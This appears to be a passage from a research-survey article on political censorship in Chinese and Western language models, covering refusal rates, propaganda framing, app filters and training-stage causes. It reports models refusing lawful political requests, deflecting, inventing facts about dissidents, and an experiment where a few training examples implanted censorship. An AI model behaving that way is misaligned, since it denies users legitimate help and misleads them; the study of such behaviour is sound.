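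The researchers expected dissidents to look worse in Baike than in Wikipedia, but on one of the two tests they did not. Baike probably had too little text about them to train the embeddings well. Of 18 dissidents, 12 had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia, even though it is much smaller. Missing text may therefore leave a model with weak associations for a person rather than negative ones.

Differences like these can affect ordinary software. Yang and Roberts trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same examples but different embeddings. Overall accuracy was almost the same, but one program labeled a headline negative with Baike's embeddings and positive with Wikipedia's. In that headline, Taiwan's leader Tsai Ing-wen hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does.

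The comparison of the two encyclopedias could not isolate the effect of censorship, because their contributors differ and censorship itself influences who contributes and what those contributors know.

Ahmed and colleagues applied the idea to modern chatbots. They trained a classifier to identify "sanitised" text, which has been through censorship or self-censorship, using Baike as the example of sanitised text and Wikipedia as the example of other text. The classifier was 91% accurate on news articles. It labelled 93% of articles from Chinese state media as sanitised and 87% of articles from the Chinese edition of The New York Times as not sanitised. However, these publications differ in much more than censorship. The classifier measures how closely a text resembles writing published under Chinese controls, and it cannot detect that a particular fact is missing.

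The researchers gave seven American models the same requests in simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, and in traditional characters, which Taiwan and Hong Kong use. This avoids most of the problems of comparing Chinese with English, because the wording stays the same. In one example, ChatGPT was asked about the Uyghurs and described their festivals and "some tense relations" with Han people when answering in simplified characters, but mass detention camps and genocide when answering in traditional ones.

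The overall results were less clear. For sensitive subjects, GPT-4o, two Gemini 1.5 models and Llama 3.2 produced significantly more sanitised-looking text in simplified characters. GPT-4o Mini did not, and the two Claude models tended to produce more of it in traditional characters. Llama also showed a significant difference on a control set of random nouns, so its result may have little to do with censorship. The paper concludes that all seven models show some censorship bias, but its evidence includes any significant difference in refusals, even where a model refused more often in traditional characters. The paper acknowledges that cultural differences, or the amount of text in each script, could explain part of the results. The study supports an effect in some models but does not show how much of it comes from deletion and how much from official text.

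### The corpora of DeepSeek and Qwen

The 1.64% figure comes from CulturaX, which is not the corpus DeepSeek or Qwen used. Outsiders cannot run the matching test on those companies' training text, so no equivalent figure is available for a Chinese model.

The share could well be higher. The filters that Chinese rules require would normally keep scripted news and remove critical pages, which would raise the official share of what remains. Some Chinese developers have also favoured domestic sources. Yang and Roberts noted in 2021 that builders of Chinese language models, including Baidu's ERNIE, were drawing on Baidu Baike. But a company that selects strictly for quality might discard much of the repetitive official prose on ordinary web pages.

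Memorisation tests partly get around the secrecy, and the 2026 replication included DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-Max. But a recited slogan is weak evidence of how much state text a corpus contains, and no test of this kind can show what a developer removed.

The replication also compared nine newer models directly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Chinese web text alone is unlikely to explain that, since its influence on American models is clearest in Chinese. Pan and Xu likewise found larger differences between Chinese and foreign models than between languages, which suggests that developers' choices play a large part.

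## How DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models answer

Chinese chatbots censor answers in several ways, some of them hard for a user to notice. Researchers have recorded at least five:

- The model refuses. When Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it said it could not answer and called itself an assistant designed to give "helpful and harmless responses".
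- The model answers in official wording. In July 2025 food containing industrial pigments gave hundreds of children lead poisoning. Asked about the scandal, DeepSeek replied that the government's priority was to protect people's lives and health, according to *Controlling information in the age of AI*.
- The model leaves out the main fact. Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about internet censorship. It said that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" and did not mention the Great Firewall.
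- The model invents something. Another answer that Pan and Xu collected describes Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.
- The app deletes the answer. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, asked Qwen's chat service who leads China. The model wrote that it was Xi Jinping, and the app replaced this with a warning about inappropriate content.

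Invention is the hardest of these to interpret, because models also make things up when they have read too little about a subject.

### Pan and Xu's 145 questions

In the best-known comparison of Chinese and foreign models, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually before it blocked the whole edition. Each model received every question in 100 separate conversations, in random order, though Baidu's Ernie Bot had fewer.

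When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models, versions of GPT and Llama, refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when refusals were excluded.

Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers failed this test, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. Baichuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the GPT models' range. The scoring method agreed with human judges only 83% of the time, so small differences between these rates mean little.

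Some refusals had no obvious political cause. DeepSeek would not give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

Pan and Xu tested seven of the nine models in 2023, and DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025.

### Tests of newer models

Current Chinese models seem to refuse factual questions less often, with DeepSeek as the main exception. In October 2026 the testing company Vals AI published results from hundreds of sensitive questions about China, asked in five languages. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, while most other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed Beijing's position instead. Some answers were openly critical, however. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered yes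 and added that the United Nations and others had documented the violations extensively.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026), a study of models that describe images, found a similar change within one company's products. The researchers tested seven Chinese and two foreign models on 200 images covering ten sensitive topics. They also used altered versions of some images and asked questions without any image. They collected 21,708 answers in Chinese and English, and an AI judge marked whether each was a refusal and, separately, whether it advanced the Chinese government's account. One answer, for example, described the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade.

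The study included four generations of Qwen:

| Model | Answers with official framing | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.0% | 4.6% |

A user can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but may not notice a slanted description. The trend has other possible causes. The newer models are somewhat larger, the last has a different architecture, and the typical answer became about four times as long, which leaves more room for a political phrase. Official framing is also hard to judge. The human experts who checked a sample often disagreed, and the AI judge missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts had marked, so the true rates are probably higher than those in the table.

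Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, published a larger set of questions on 28 September. It contains 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and internet censorship, according to Jarvis AI's Czech report *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, gave balanced answers 17% to 41% of the time. Two Western models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Small, did so 70% and 92% of the time. Aleph Alpha judged balance with its own evaluation system, and it competes with Chinese developers by selling "sovereign" AI to governments and businesses. It has published its method and example answers, so others can check the results.

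DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions. In the 2026 replication of Waight and colleagues' study, which asked about many countries, it refused 22.5%, slightly less than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *Model Audit*. A refusal rate therefore means little unless readers know which questions were asked. Some results also changed substantially when Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, and the models reasoned more about which answer was expected.

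CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) covers research in which Qwen, a model that users have downloaded more than three billion times, did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. CBS also writes that Qwen "has no memory" of Tiananmen Square, but a model can fail to acknowledge an event covered in its training data.

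Chinese models still refuse many requests for practical help. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as drafting a statement or organising a petition. Each request had three versions that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. In English, Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi together refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in a fictional place. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to give one for Chinese cities.

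The four models were also more reluctant to help organise people than to help someone express an opinion, even in support of the government. They refused 54% of requests to organise pro-government activity and 24% of requests to write something pro-government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors removed calls for collective action more consistently than criticism. American models showed a weaker version of the same behaviour, refusing 23% of requests set in China and almost none set elsewhere, so Chinese regulation can't be the only cause of such caution.

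When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected in 23% of answers, compared with 2% in English. For instance, they sent the user to official channels. A test that counts only refusals would miss these deflections.

### The filter in the app

The clearest evidence of app filters comes from Ablove and colleagues, who recorded the data passing between five Chinese chat services and a user's browser in March 2025. They asked 80 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. Of the 240 resulting prompts, Baidu's service blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14.

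The filters can act before the model starts to answer, during or after a web search, or while the answer is appearing. Blocks on questions were very consistent. Qwen, DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi all blocked the Chinese version of "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" before the model started to answer. Blocks on answers were erratic, probably because a model words its answer differently each time and only some versions trigger the filter. Of the 349 questions that had an answer blocked at least once, only 29 had it blocked in all five attempts.

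DeepSeek and Qwen had usually sent almost the whole answer to the browser before the app removed it, so the services could produce the text that the filter hid. Some of that text may have come from web searches, which the researchers had switched on. But their figures imply that roughly half of DeepSeek's deleted answers involved no search, so the model itself must have supplied much of the information.

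### Censorship in the model itself

Naseh and colleagues also found extensive censorship in the downloadable version of R1, which DeepSeek's app filter does not affect. They collected about 10,030 English prompts, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, that R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 answered 97.3% of them with a stock response favourable to China and refused the other 2.7%. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped that step for these prompts.

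The researchers had picked those prompts because R1 censored them, so they also wrote 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored more than 90% of the questions on 86 of the subjects.

Zhipu's GLM model also keeps some of this behaviour when a foreign company hosts it. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, tested the version that the French company Mistral offers its customers. That version gave propaganda or refused to answer 64% of the time in Chinese and 47% in English.

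Some censorship must therefore come from training. Chinese companies have a reason to put it there, since the national standard requires tests of a model's direct output, including whether it refuses certain questions. But censorship that persists in a downloaded model could come from either pre-training or post-training, because both change the same files.

### Pre-training or post-training

Pan and Xu tried to separate the causes of the refusals by comparing answers in Chinese and English. If gaps and propaganda in Chinese text were the cause, they reasoned, models should refuse more often in Chinese. The models did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The latter also shrank on the 30 least sensitive questions. Pan and Xu concluded that training data, weaker technology and different customers could not fully explain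 the refusals.

The argument is weakest in assuming that censored training data would mainly affect answers in Chinese. China's rules for training data also cover foreign text, so a developer may filter its English data too, and its model would then have little information about a dissident in either language. A filter that removes particular topics would also leave answers to less sensitive questions unaffected. Filtered data could therefore produce both of the patterns Pan and Xu found. They also counted a short reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I do not know", so some refusals may have reflected a real lack of information. And they tested the models through the developers' online interfaces, which can have their own filters, such as the one Liu and colleagues encountered at Qwen.

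The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the generative AI regulation took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the Chinese models that followed. This is a further hint that the regulation led to more refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins may also explain the difference. Pan and Xu warn that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

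A better way to separate the two stages is to test whether the model has the information it withholds. If developers removed a subject from the data before pre-training, the model should have little to say about it under any conditions. If they later trained the model to avoid the subject, it should still contain the facts.

R1 contains most of the facts it censors. Naseh and colleagues got the downloaded model to fully answer almost 98% of the prompts it had censored. They compared these answers with those from R1-1776, a version that the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship. One AI judge rated the original model's answers more accurate in 58% of comparisons, and another did so in 62.5%. A model never trained on text about these subjects could hardly have done so well, though some of the recovered answers may be wrong.

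DeepSeek's V3 chatbot provides further evidence that R1's censorship comes from post-training. The company built both models on the same pre-trained model, yet V3 censored only about 13% of the 10,030 prompts. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the researchers chose prompts that R1 censored, but R1's high censorship rate on the new questions suggests that the gap is real.

DeepSeek also made six smaller models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on examples from R1. All six censored 0.3% of the prompts or less, and those built on Alibaba's Qwen did so hardly more often than those built on Meta's Llama. If Alibaba's pre-training data had caused this kind of censorship, the Qwen-based models should have censored more. This test would not have detected subtler bias.

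Post-training can have this effect with few examples. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, a small Qwen model gave censored answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science barely fell, but some of the censorship spread to other political subjects. This spread might explain odd refusals like the one about the Great Wall.

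There is less evidence of this kind for other Chinese models. Kimi's petition answers are suggestive, because the model could clearly write the plan and withheld it only for Chinese cities. But Liu and colleagues say their experiment cannot separate the effects of training data, post-training and filters.

Training data probably has more influence on official wording than on refusals. Yang and colleagues found official framing in 16% of answers to Chinese prompts and 6% of answers to English ones, and every model showed the same tendency. The difference between Chinese and foreign models was less certain because its size depended heavily on which AI model graded the answers. Pan and Xu measured refusals and inaccuracy rather than official framing, so their results don't necessarily conflict with these.

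Mendès France reports that Mistral Medium, although a French company developed it, denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, but in none of its ten answers in French and English. The model may have learned this from Chinese web pages or from text generated by Chinese models.

Aleph Alpha suspects that training data from Chinese models explains why an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, followed the Party line in 17% of its answers. According to Jarvis AI, about 3,500 of the model's 9.3 million post-training examples came from DeepSeek and Qwen. That is about 0.04%, far below the share in the Taiwan experiment, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Censorship inherited this way may be reversible. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes research that found the censorship could be undone, involving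 a model that the company CTGT trained on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

A model's answers may differ between languages for reasons other than its training text. Ozerov asked models the same questions but told them that they were working inside a company in a particular country. Some gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. A model may treat a question in Chinese as a similar clue about who is asking and adjust its answer.
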